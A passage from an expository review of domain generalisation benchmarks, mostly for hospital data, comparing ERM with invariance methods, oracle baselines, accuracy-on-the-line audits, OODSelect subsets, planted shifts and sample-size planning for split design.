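| MOOSA | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| Target-only oracle | 74.5 | 99.9 |

The paper's summary calls the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for its sentiment analysis task, where the best method gained one point, but not for these two. In the kitchens, SimMMDG closed 5.1 points of the 11.5-point gap between ERM and the oracle. So a method can beat ERM on a split between real places where the shift substantially reduces performance.

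Environment labels probably contribute little to these gains, though. JAT and GMP are designed to learn features that are invariant between environments, and in the kitchens they gained less than SimMMDG and MOOSA. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one type of signal from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several types. These tasks don't require knowing which kitchen a recording came from. The motor results are less clear, because GMP did nearly as well as MOOSA there. The ranking also changes with the task, since MBCD was the best method in the kitchens when using video and sound but did worse than ERM on the motor.

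Grouping the same patients by scanner or treatment protocol could give a different result, so ERM's advantage over a method that uses hospital labels doesn't show that grouping the data is useless.

### When stable features predict too little

Even a method that perfectly separated stable from site-dependent features might lose to ERM, because discarding the site-dependent ones also discards information. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, prove this under simple assumptions. Let X_s be the stable inputs and X_u the unstable ones, and suppose that X_u adds some information about the outcome in every environment. Then

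Hₑ(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the inputs are known. The right-hand side is the same everywhere, so a model that uses only stable inputs has the same performance ceiling at every site. A model that also uses the unstable inputs correctly could always do better.

In the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, but only for a model that has learned the reversed relationship. A model can't learn this without data from that environment, so the higher accuracy that colour allows may be unattainable.

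MaskGen, a method by Diaz and colleagues, feeds a network both the original scan and features from a pretrained model that change little between scanners. It randomly hides some of these inputs during training so that the network can't rely on the scan alone. One of their six tests is a site split for outlining the prostate in MRI scans. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with a human outline and is 100 for a perfect match.

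| Method | Full training data | Five training patients |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.0 | 27.8 |
| MixUp (blends training scans) | 82.5 | 53.2 |
| GIN+IPA (alters their appearance) | 84.1 | 27.9 |
| MaskGen | 84.7 | 64.2 |

With full training data, all the methods score similarly, and even one that adapted to unlabelled scans from the test sites reached only 85.4. When trained on five patients, MaskGen more than doubled ERM's score, but the shortage of data explains much of ERM's failure there. None of these methods needs environment labels, which Diaz and colleagues say are rare in medical imaging datasets. In validation, training on the stable features alone gave inconsistent results across the six datasets, as expected if those features sometimes miss useful information.

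Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the popular idea that the stable features are the causes of the outcome. If a disease has the same causes everywhere, a model based on them should transfer better than one that also uses symptoms or other correlates. They used 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and selected the features with a causal influence on each outcome. On every task, models trained on all the features were more accurate in both old and new environments than models trained only on the causal ones. Restricting models to the causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between old and new environments either. Causal methods for domain generalisation did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

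*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what this shows. Several of the causal features related to the outcome differently across environments, while some of the non-causal ones were stable. On this view, the experiment doesn't show that stable features are useless, because its causal features weren't stable. This is plausible for tabular data, where a missing variable can change how even a true cause relates to the outcome, as English proficiency did for income in Puerto Rico. But a developer who picks features by causal reasoning faces the same problem, so the advice to use all available features still stands for tasks like these.

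If stable features predict too little, ERM would outperform methods that rely on them however many hospitals a benchmark had, as long as the shifts stayed moderate. In the two-hospital example of anchor regression, using the direct effect alone was best only when the new hospital was shifted far beyond the training hospitals. A split with a mild shift would favour ERM for the same reason, even though ERM would do badly at a more extreme site.

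### Tuning and strong baselines

Some of the failures may come from how researchers implement and tune the methods. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable relation on very simple problems, closely modelled on the ones that motivated it, and then generalise worse than ERM. This can happen even with perfect knowledge of each training distribution, and sampling error makes it worse because IRM is extremely sensitive to such error. IRM's failure on hospital data is therefore weak evidence against the idea behind the method.

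Li and colleagues suggest that the methods in DomainBed differ mainly in the complexity of the models they produce. Their bound implies that a model for unseen environments should be simpler than one for familiar environments, because it can overfit to the training environments as well as to the training examples. They recommend using ordinary ERM with stronger regularisation (a penalty on complexity) and choosing its strength by leaving out one environment at a time. They confirm this on DomainBed data with linear models, whose complexity is easier to control than that of a deep network.

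This contradicts DomainBed's finding that leaving out environments is a worse way to choose a model. For ERM, it lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points, but most of that drop came from Colored MNIST, which has only two training environments at a time. Leaving one out means choosing settings for a model trained on a single environment, so no method can compare environments. On the other six datasets, the drop averaged 0.8 points. In WILDS, where most datasets have many more environments, validating on unseen ones worked as well or better.

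The remaining explanation is that ordinary training already finds most of the features that transfer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, varied image augmentation and careful tuning, all of which also improve performance in familiar environments. On the prostate split, the ERM baseline of Diaz and colleagues scored 83.0, while nnU-Net, a widely used program for such tasks, scored 71.6 with its default settings. Both were trained without environment labels, yet their scores differ by nearly seven times as much as those of ERM and MaskGen. When a new method beats a weakly trained baseline, augmentation may therefore explain the improvement.

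Gardner and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in old and new environments, although some of this is because certain tasks are easier than others in both. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) shows that this pattern weakens or disappears when the shift reverses spurious correlations.

When an oracle does much better than ERM on a split, good features can't fully explain a tie between ERM and another method, because the ERM model still gets something wrong there. It may compute the right features but weight them badly for the new site. A hospital can check this by freezing the network and refitting only the final layer to local patients. If the refitted model matches the oracle, a method that changes how the network learns features would help little at that hospital, and a small local sample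 may be enough to correct the weights.

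## Whether a real shift is the kind the methods are built for

When an oracle beats ERM at a new site, local data would help there. Methods such as IRM address only one possible reason for this gap, which is that ERM relies on a feature whose relation to the outcome does not hold at the new site, and a model that ignored the feature would do better. A shift can also lower performance for other reasons.

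### How far a spurious feature must weaken

Suppose a model predicts an outcome Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from two features. In the training data, each feature equals Y plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The first feature is stable, meaning that its relationship to Y is the same at every site. The second is spurious, and at the new site its mean given Y is mY instead of Y. If m = 1, nothing has changed; if m = 0, the feature is pure noise; and if m = −1, its correlation with Y has reversed.

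Given enough data, ERM learns to add the two features and predict the sign of the sum. At the new site, this sum has mean (1 + m)Y and variance 2. An oracle trained there would multiply the spurious feature by m before adding it, which is the best possible weight. The accuracies at the new site are

ERM: Φ( (1 + m) / √2 )

Stable feature only: Φ(1)

Oracle: Φ( √(1 + m²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

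| m | ERM | Stable feature only | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% | 87% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 84% | 92% |

Ignoring the spurious feature helps only if (1 + m)/√2 is less than 1, which means m < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. The feature has to lose almost 59 percent of its strength. If its mean instead stays at Y but extra noise increases its variance, ignoring it helps once the variance exceeds 3.

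At m = 0.5, the shift is real. ERM's accuracy has fallen from 92 to 86 percent, and the oracle beats it by about a point. A method that halved the weight of the spurious feature would match the oracle and gain that point. But a method that identified the stable feature perfectly and used nothing else would come last on this split, and a researcher might conclude that it doesn't work.

A positive gap between the oracle and ERM is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a test of invariance. With enough data, the oracle does at least as well as a model that uses only the stable feature, because the oracle could also learn to ignore the spurious one. So if the oracle can't beat ERM, that model can't either.

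Even a large gap between ERM and the oracle doesn't show that the shift is one the methods can handle. Suppose m stays at 1 and we add a third feature that is pure noise in training but has mean 2Y at the new site. ERM gives this feature no weight and stays at 92 percent accuracy, while the oracle reaches 99. No method could recover those seven points without data from the new site, and dropping the spurious feature would still lower accuracy by eight points.

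### Accuracy on the line

Calculating m for a real hospital requires knowing which features are spurious. Without that knowledge, researchers can still train many models and check whether those that do better on data from the training sites also do better at the new site. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks. On many shifts, a model's accuracy on the training distribution predicted its accuracy on the new one almost exactly.

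They plotted the two accuracies against each other after applying the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into 1 and 98 percent into 2. The table shows how much of the variation between models a straight line explained.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | a newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
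| ImageNet (photographs) | a newly collected version, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, before 2013 | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

In the experiments on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's settings, training it longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. If the line holds for the sites a developer cares about, the developer can choose a model for a new site by picking the one with the highest accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues also argue that a robust training method should produce models that lie above ERM's line, because ordinary improvements already raise accuracy on both distributions.

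Models' accuracies on the old and new data can fall close to a line even when the shift lowers accuracy a lot. This happens in FMoW, where the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. The split resembles the m = 0.5 row more than the m = −1 row, because local data would help but there is no sign that relying less on what ERM has learned would.

To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple model with d features. The shift multiplies the average of every feature by α, multiplies the standard deviation σ of the noise by γ, and adds a push of size β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

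| Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

with probability at least 1 − δ. If β, γ and σ are all 1, the right-hand side is below 0.01 for 100,000 features and δ = 0.05, so the points lie almost exactly on a line. In so many dimensions, a random push almost never points along the few directions that a classifier uses.

A reversed spurious feature is different because the shift is concentrated in a feature that ERM relies on. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of the shift, and the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can then break down. The two-feature example shows why the direction matters. ERM gets 76 percent whether both features lose half their strength or the spurious feature alone becomes noise. But when both features weaken, a model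 that uses only the stable feature gets 69 percent instead of 84, and the oracle does no better than ERM.

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relation between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the test hospital in Camelyon17, the one hospital split they examined. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50 to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and strong image augmentation only reduced it. The spread could come from features that fail at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues suggest it could also arise because patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set contains much less independent information than its size suggests. When they imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, the scores on the shifted data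 became more erratic.

### What the line implies about a benchmark

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and three co-authors turned this pattern into a criterion for benchmarks. If a split contains a spurious feature that fails at the test site, models that rely on it more will do better on familiar data and worse at the new site. If the two accuracies rise together instead, the split doesn't contain the failure it is supposed to test for.

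Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the paper's two main terms. A benchmark is *misspecified* if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well to the test data. It is *well-specified* if it tests models on correlations they should have ignored. According to Salaudeen's earlier work, a split is suitable if the non-causal correlations reverse at the test site, or if their signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. In the two-feature example, "weak enough" means m below 0.414.

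The audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and most showed accuracy on the line. By this criterion, ERM's good results on those datasets are not evidence that it resists spurious features, nor is the failure of IRM or CORAL to beat it evidence against those methods. Stanford HAI reports that the paper recommends preferring benchmarks without this pattern, avoiding averages over datasets, and reconsidering the choice of models by scores that don't reflect the intended use. Averaging is a problem in DomainBed because Colored MNIST, its only dataset with a reversed correlation, contributes just a seventh of each method's overall score.

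It isn't surprising that most natural datasets fail the criterion. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes *diversity shift*, in which the new environment contains features the training environments lack, from *correlation shift*, in which a feature's relation to the label changes. Much of the earlier research used datasets dominated by diversity shift. A new camera or an unfamiliar drawing style can make a model less accurate without reversing the relation between the label and any feature the model uses.

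Whether a split is well-specified also depends on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a third training environment to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in the new environment, the tested methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than elsewhere. When colour agreed only 20 percent of the time, most of that difference disappeared, probably because the digit had become a better predictor than colour for ERM to use. With environments of equal size, colour agrees with the label 80 percent of the time across the first training pool and 63 percent across the second, while the digit is right 75 percent of the time in both. A large collection of hospitals could likewise include some where a misleading feature already points the other way, and holding out one more such hospital would then test very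 little.

### The pattern depends on which models are compared

The argument from accuracy on the line has a weak point: it needs models that differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Take the two-feature example at m = 0, where ignoring that feature would raise accuracy from 76 to 84 percent. Now train a collection of ERM models that all give the two features equal weight but differ in quality, because some add random errors of their own. For each of them,

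Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = ½ Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

This is a perfect line with a positive slope. The best model on it drops from 92 percent in distribution to 76 percent out of distribution, and a worse one drops from 84 to 69. By the criterion, the split would look misspecified, even though the shift is the kind that invariance should help with. A model that uses only the stable feature scores 84 percent on both distributions, 15 points above the line.

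A line among ERM models therefore doesn't rule out a harmful spurious feature. The line is stronger evidence against one if the models use the available features in different proportions, and stronger still if models trained with methods that try to discard unstable features also fall on it.

Studies of Camelyon17 disagree about how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are related. Miller and colleagues found no clear relation. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found an inverse relation on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 944 models and found strong positive correlations at two held-out hospitals. All three studies used slides from the same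 public dataset, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models and test hospitals.

### Subsets in which better models do worse

A held-out site can also contain both kinds of patient. Suppose that at a new hospital the spurious feature works normally for 90 percent of patients and is reversed for the other 10 percent. ERM is right for 88 percent of all patients, and a model that uses only the stable feature is right for 84 percent. ERM scores higher overall, even though its predictions are no better than chance for the 10 percent of patients whose spurious feature is reversed.

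Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such groups without knowing what defines them. It works in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training environments and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from those environments.
2. Record which examples from the test environment each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a fixed number of test examples for which the correlation between the two accuracies, across models, is as low as possible.
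4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the choice.

Trying every possible subset would take too long, so step 3 gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if they don't add up to the intended number. The table gives the largest subsets found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses the models' rank order, so a few unusual models affect it less.

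| Test environment | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from Boston | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (a photo collection) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
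| Terra Incognita (a camera trap) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The paper's summary refers to subsets of more than half the test set, but only the chest X-rays reached that size. CivilComments might also reach it, because the next size they tried was 50,000. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays, but not for hospital 5 or PACS, where the rank correlation stays positive. A minority of models with extreme scores probably produced the negative correlation in those two cases.

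### Could the selection create the pattern by itself?

OODSelect searches for examples on which better models fail, so finding some is unsurprising. With enough examples and few enough models, some could turn up even if the models' errors were random. The main safeguard is testing on separate models, since a subset that fits the quirks of one group of models should not produce a negative correlation in another.

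Many of the networks are closely related, so the separate models might still share those quirks. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with whole families of networks kept apart, for example by choosing the X-rays with one type of network and testing on another. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear. Random subsets kept a positive correlation once they contained more than a few dozen examples. So did subsets of the images least similar to the training images, as measured with CLIP. The method also tended to pick the same examples again when it was set to select a larger subset.

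These controls make it unlikely that the subsets are pure noise, but they don't show that a spurious feature is responsible, because wrong labels could produce the same result. In a two-class task, a model that recognises the true class of 70 percent of some wrongly labelled images scores 30 percent on them, and a model that recognises 90 percent scores 10 percent. Better models, including any held back for testing, do worse on such images whatever features they use.

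Salaudeen and colleagues address the possibility of wrong labels by looking at the examples that the most models got wrong, and report correlations near zero. For the smallest subsets the correlation is exactly zero, presumably because every model gets every example wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. In larger subsets it is often negative, reaching −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the same number selected by OODSelect. This control therefore can't exclude wrong labels, particularly among images on which the models disagree.

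Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which they had not trained on any of these datasets, and found clearly positive correlations on the selected subsets. This is some evidence against wrong labels as the explanation, because wrong labels should have made the better vision-language models score worse too. The evidence is weak for the X-rays, since general-purpose models may read them poorly, and their scores may mostly reflect how readily each one answers "no finding".

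The size of a subset can also mislead. Imagine 10,000 test images, on which a weak model and a strong one perform as follows:

| Images | Number | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 4,500 | 60% | 80% |
| Misleading | 500 | 60% | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 80% | 87% |
| Easy and misleading | 5,500 | 96% | 93% |

The last row is a subset containing 55 percent of the images, and the stronger model does worse on it. That result comes from only 5 percent of the images, and every model gets the rest of the subset right. The 55,000 X-rays may also include images that every model gets right, so the figure of 77 percent doesn't mean that better models do worse for three quarters of the patients.

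Knowing what the selected examples have in common would help. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, and 68 percent of it was labelled with an unusual condition of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61 percent of the full set. The share with no finding was almost the same (39 and 38 percent), so the difference is not simply in how many patients were sick. For the natural images, Salaudeen and colleagues used AI models to describe the differences, but they consider the results inconsistent. For example, one description of the selected VLCS images, which show street scenes and objects, was "x-ray or radiographic".

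A stronger test would hold out examples as well as models. One could describe the subset by a recorded attribute, such as a device in the image, then collect new patients with that attribute and check whether better models do worse on them. Running OODSelect on held-out images from the training hospitals would also be a useful comparison. If it found equally large subsets there, finding such subsets at other hospitals would not be evidence of a shift between hospitals.

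According to the preprint's abstract, accuracy on the line "is often an artifact" of combining different examples. The published version has "can be an artifact" instead, and the evidence supports this weaker wording.

### When ERM's success is the right answer

If correlations rarely reverse between real hospitals, a benchmark on which ERM wins may accurately reflect how methods perform in practice. A developer supplying a model to a new hospital wants to know what works there, so it would be odd to discard a representative set of hospitals because the simplest method did best on it. Using all available features also worked better in Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks.

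In the two-feature example, suppose the spurious feature keeps its meaning at most new hospitals and reverses completely at a share q of them. ERM's average accuracy is then about 92 − 42q percent, compared with 84 percent for a model that uses only the stable feature. ERM is better on average unless more than 19 percent of hospitals reverse the feature. Estimating q, like estimating performance drops, requires hospitals that were not chosen for being difficult.

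The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Teney and colleagues cite a large earlier study that found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any dataset, but they report several inverse correlations. They warn that when the correlation is inverse, choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data, as many benchmarks recommend, can pick the wrong one. The average is also the measure most favourable to ERM. A regulator concerned with the worst case could reasonably prefer the model that scores 84 percent everywhere.

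Another objection is that a correlation can hold at every hospital and still be dangerous. Salaudeen and colleagues make this point about historical biases, such as the association between occupation and gender. If both the training and test data contain the bias, a model that relies on it appears to generalise well while doing worse for people who don't fit the pattern.

Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study in which a model learned to detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat it. Treated patients at other hospitals have tubes too, so the shortcut would probably keep working at a held-out hospital. It fails for undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need the model. Splitting patients by whether they have a tube would reveal this failure, but holding out more hospitals would not.

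## Designing a split that can test domain generalisation

A researcher with records from several hospitals can design a split, and check that it is fit for comparing training methods, in seven steps:

1. State whether the split should estimate performance at new hospitals or compare training methods.
2. Choose an outcome whose relation to the inputs could plausibly vary between hospitals.
3. Calculate how many patients a test site needs, and exclude smaller sites before looking at any scores.
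4. Divide each remaining site's patients at random into a selection half and a scoring half.
5. In the selection halves, compare ERM with a target-only and a pooled oracle, all trained on the same number of patients. Choose test sites where an oracle leads.
6. Reserve a different site for choosing each method's settings.
7. In the scoring halves, train and test all the models afresh, and report every test site separately, with a paired interval for each difference.

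Someone who only wants to know how well a model will work elsewhere should not look for sites where an oracle leads, because selecting those sites would make the estimate too pessimistic.

### The use, the task and the sites

A description of the benchmark's intended use should include how much data the new hospital would have. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) holds out one intensive care dataset at a time and trains on the rest. It compares this to a hospital with little usable data adopting and adapting a model built on open data. But adapting a model requires local data, and once a hospital has enough, the problem is no longer domain generalisation as Londschien and colleagues use the term. A test without adaptation represents a hospital with almost no recorded outcomes of its own.

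The range of hospitals a model will serve also matters when choosing a split. Zhang and colleagues point out that ERM could do well for a model used only in large American hospitals, even if the model relies on correlations peculiar to the United States. For a model meant for worldwide use, they think it could be worth accepting worse performance in America in exchange for invariance. A split between American regions can't inform a decision about that trade-off.

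Readmission and length of stay are better outcomes than death for comparing methods, because they depend more on local policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking clinicians which causal relations they already know. The researcher could then name a suspect input in advance, such as a drug that some hospitals give more readily, and check whether its relation to the outcome varies among the training hospitals. If it doesn't, methods can't detect the problem from the environment labels. All hospitals should define the outcome the same way, since no method can predict another hospital's labelling convention.

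The separate scoring half guards against the noise that dominated the ranking of eICU hospitals. If a researcher tests 127 identical hospitals and accepts those where an oracle leads significantly, with a 2.5 percent chance of a false positive at each, about three will pass by luck. The oracle's apparent lead at those hospitals should disappear on new patients.

For the oracle comparison, the researcher can draw a random sample of external patients as large as the local training set. The pooled oracle can take half its patients from each source, so that the external patients don't outweigh the local ones. The results should also include an ERM model trained on all the external data, because a real hospital would use that model. Zhang and colleagues note that very few benchmarks report an oracle, although a hospital could easily train a model on its own data. In their experiments, models trained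 on the hospital's own data beat domain generalisation methods in almost all cases.

### Choosing settings without the test site

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. One such rule is to choose them on a separate validation site, but this helps only if that site differs from the training sites in roughly the way the test site does. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ERM models for chest X-rays, choosing them on a collection from Bethesda instead of the training collections from Boston and Stanford. AUROC in PadChest, the test collection from Alicante, fell from 0.862 to 0.845 for the eight findings and from 0.718 to 0.697 for pneumonia. Nothing suggests that Bethesda differs from Boston and Stanford in the way that Alicante does.

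Researchers can also tune to the test site unintentionally, for example by narrowing the range of settings after seeing earlier test results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the possible effect by choosing settings directly on test accuracy. For one group of environments in NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by context, accuracy rose by 1.26 points when they chose settings for a single test environment and by 0.72 when they chose the same settings for three. They therefore recommend testing every trained model on several environments.

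### How many patients an oracle comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an oracle's lead of 0.03 in AUROC, about the size of the lead on the eight findings in PadChest. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The standard error of the difference must then be at most

0.03 / (1.96 + 0.84) = 0.0107

where 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and 0.84 from the chance of detection.

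Let ERM's true AUROC be 0.86 and the oracle's 0.89, and let 11.48 percent of patients die, as in Zhang and colleagues' data. With n₁ deaths in the test set, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives variances of about 0.0576/n₁ for ERM and 0.0474/n₁ for the oracle. If their scores have correlation r, the variance of the difference is

(0.0576 + 0.0474 − 2r √(0.0576 × 0.0474)) / n₁ ≈ (0.105 − 0.104r) / n₁

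Setting this equal to 0.0107² gives the number of deaths required:

| Correlation between the two scores | Deaths in the test set | Patients in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 920 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 460 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 190 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 830 |

The correlation isn't known in advance, but a pilot study with a paired bootstrap can estimate it. Detecting a lead of 0.015 would take about four times as many patients.

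These figures leave out the variation between training runs. Suppose that retraining alone changes each model's AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.01, roughly what Zhang and colleagues saw in their pooled oracle, though theirs also includes the effect of new data splits. With one run of each model, this adds 0.0002 to the variance of the difference, which is more than the 0.000115 allowed, so no number of patients would be enough. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the added variance enough that, with a correlation of 0.8, the test needs about 230 deaths, or 2,000 patients.

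The oracle also needs local patients for training. To avoid giving up test patients, the researcher can divide a site's patients into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every patient has served as a test case. Even so, a site needs about 4,000 patients to supply both a selection half and a scoring half. In Zhang and colleagues' version of eICU, the South, Midwest and West are large enough, but the Northeast and every individual hospital are too small. A study of individual hospitals would need a larger database or a more common outcome.

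### Planting a shift

When no natural split qualifies, a researcher can create one. Zhang and colleagues kept the eICU regions and the task of predicting death, and planted a misleading relation in three ways:

- **A corrupted copy of the outcome.** They added an input that states whether the patient died, but is wrong for a set share of patients. In the strongest version, it was wrong for 0, 10 and 20 percent of patients in the three training regions and for 90 percent in the South.
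- **Noise that depends on the outcome.** They added random noise to each patient's admission weight. In training, its average was higher for patients who died than for survivors, by an amount that varied between regions. In the South it was lower.
- **Biased sampling by sex.** They dropped patients until 80 percent of the remaining men in the Midwest had died, but only 5 percent of the women. The other training regions had a similar but weaker imbalance. In the South, 10 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women died.

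The table gives AUROCs in the South, with settings chosen on data from the training regions.

| Planted relation | ERM | Best environment-aware method | Pooled oracle | Target-only oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of outcome, wrong for 10% on average in training | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.767 | 0.963 |
| The same, wrong for 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| The same, wrong for 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.911 | 0.963 |
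| Noise in weight, training regions similar | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) | 0.794 | 0.959 |
| Noise in weight, training regions more varied | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) | 0.826 | 0.959 |
| Biased sampling, sex withheld from the model | 0.766 | 0.782 (IGA) | 0.849 | 0.886 |
| Biased sampling, sex given to the model | 0.652 | 0.657 (RVP) | 0.826 | 0.896 |

The two rows on noise use the weaker of two strengths. With the stronger one, no method exceeded 0.281.

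In the first row, ERM does worse than chance because it relies on the added copy of the outcome, which is usually wrong in the South. Without that input, ERM scored 0.879, roughly what a model would score if it ignored the input completely. Natural splits never provide this reference score. IGA, the best of seven methods, recovered only a sixth of the performance ERM lost when the input was added. The true gain may be even smaller, because IGA's score and ERM's both had a standard deviation of about 0.05 and IGA was picked after the results were known.

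The choice of validation data had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues had prepared the patients with no recorded region so that the copied outcome was wrong for half of them, which made it useless as a predictor. Choosing settings on these patients raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678, almost four times IGA's gain over ERM. IRM was now the best method, with 0.733. A developer can benefit in this way only if the misleading relation already fails to hold at one of the available hospitals.

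The results in the noise rows are consistent with the theory that methods need varied environments. Making the training regions differ more raised the scores of most methods, including ERM. Under biased sampling, the environment-aware methods hardly helped. Few of them had a smaller gap than ERM between the shares of deaths detected in men and in women, and those that did generally had a lower AUROC.

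### Does success on a planted shift carry over?

A method could pass these tests and still fail in a real hospital, for reasons that Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest. Their planted relations are simple and extreme, and a model often needs to avoid only one variable. In real records, the unstable relations are subtler and spread over many variables, and nobody knows how many environments it would take to expose them. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives an example of how shortcuts accumulate. Image models were already known to rely on texture and background, and the paper found that they also use a watermark as a sign of the class "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average.

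The objection is sound when a method succeeds on a planted shift, but failure is still informative. If a method can't ignore a single input whose relation to the outcome plainly varies between training regions, we have little reason to expect it to handle a dozen weaker ones. Planted shifts are therefore useful for ruling methods out and for finding the conditions under which a method starts to help.

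Planted relations would be more informative if their strength matched real variation. A researcher could measure how much a relation, such as that between vasopressor use and death, varies among real hospitals, and then plant relations that vary as much in several inputs at once. In Zhang and colleagues' results, domain generalisation methods had only a small advantage except under extreme shifts, so they might help little at realistic strengths.

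### Natural interventions

Some events occur at a known time and change how data are generated. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for such natural interventions, with a pandemic as its example. A hospital switching to a new record system is another. Comparing the same hospital before and after the switch holds its location and much of its patient population fixed, and the researcher has a specific reason to expect certain relations in the data to stop holding.

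An intervention can still make patients harder to predict, so the comparison needs an oracle trained on data from after the change. Environments from before the event may also contain no information about what will change. Record systems are more promising than a pandemic here because hospitals replace them at different times. If six hospitals have each switched, four could supply training data from before and after their switch, the fifth could be used for validation, and data from the sixth hospital's new system could be used for the test. The training data would then show which measurements tend to change meaning when a system changes.

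### Re-splitting one dataset

A researcher can also split a single dataset by a chosen property instead of by site. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict the paths of road users, using about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One function scores each scene on a property, and another selects the scenes to hold out. The paper uses three test sets, each with about 15 percent of the scenes. The first contains the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, who are then removed. The second contains the scenes most relevant to safety, and the third contains scenes with unusual road layouts. A random split serves as the control.

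The table shows how much the error grew from familiar to held-out scenes. The error is the distance between the true end point and the closest of six predicted ones. "Naive" is a model that receives only the car's own past movement.

| Held-out scenes | Average change in error, five models | Change for the naive model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | +1.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users, removed | +21.1% | +12.3% |
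| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +3.0% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −4.6% |

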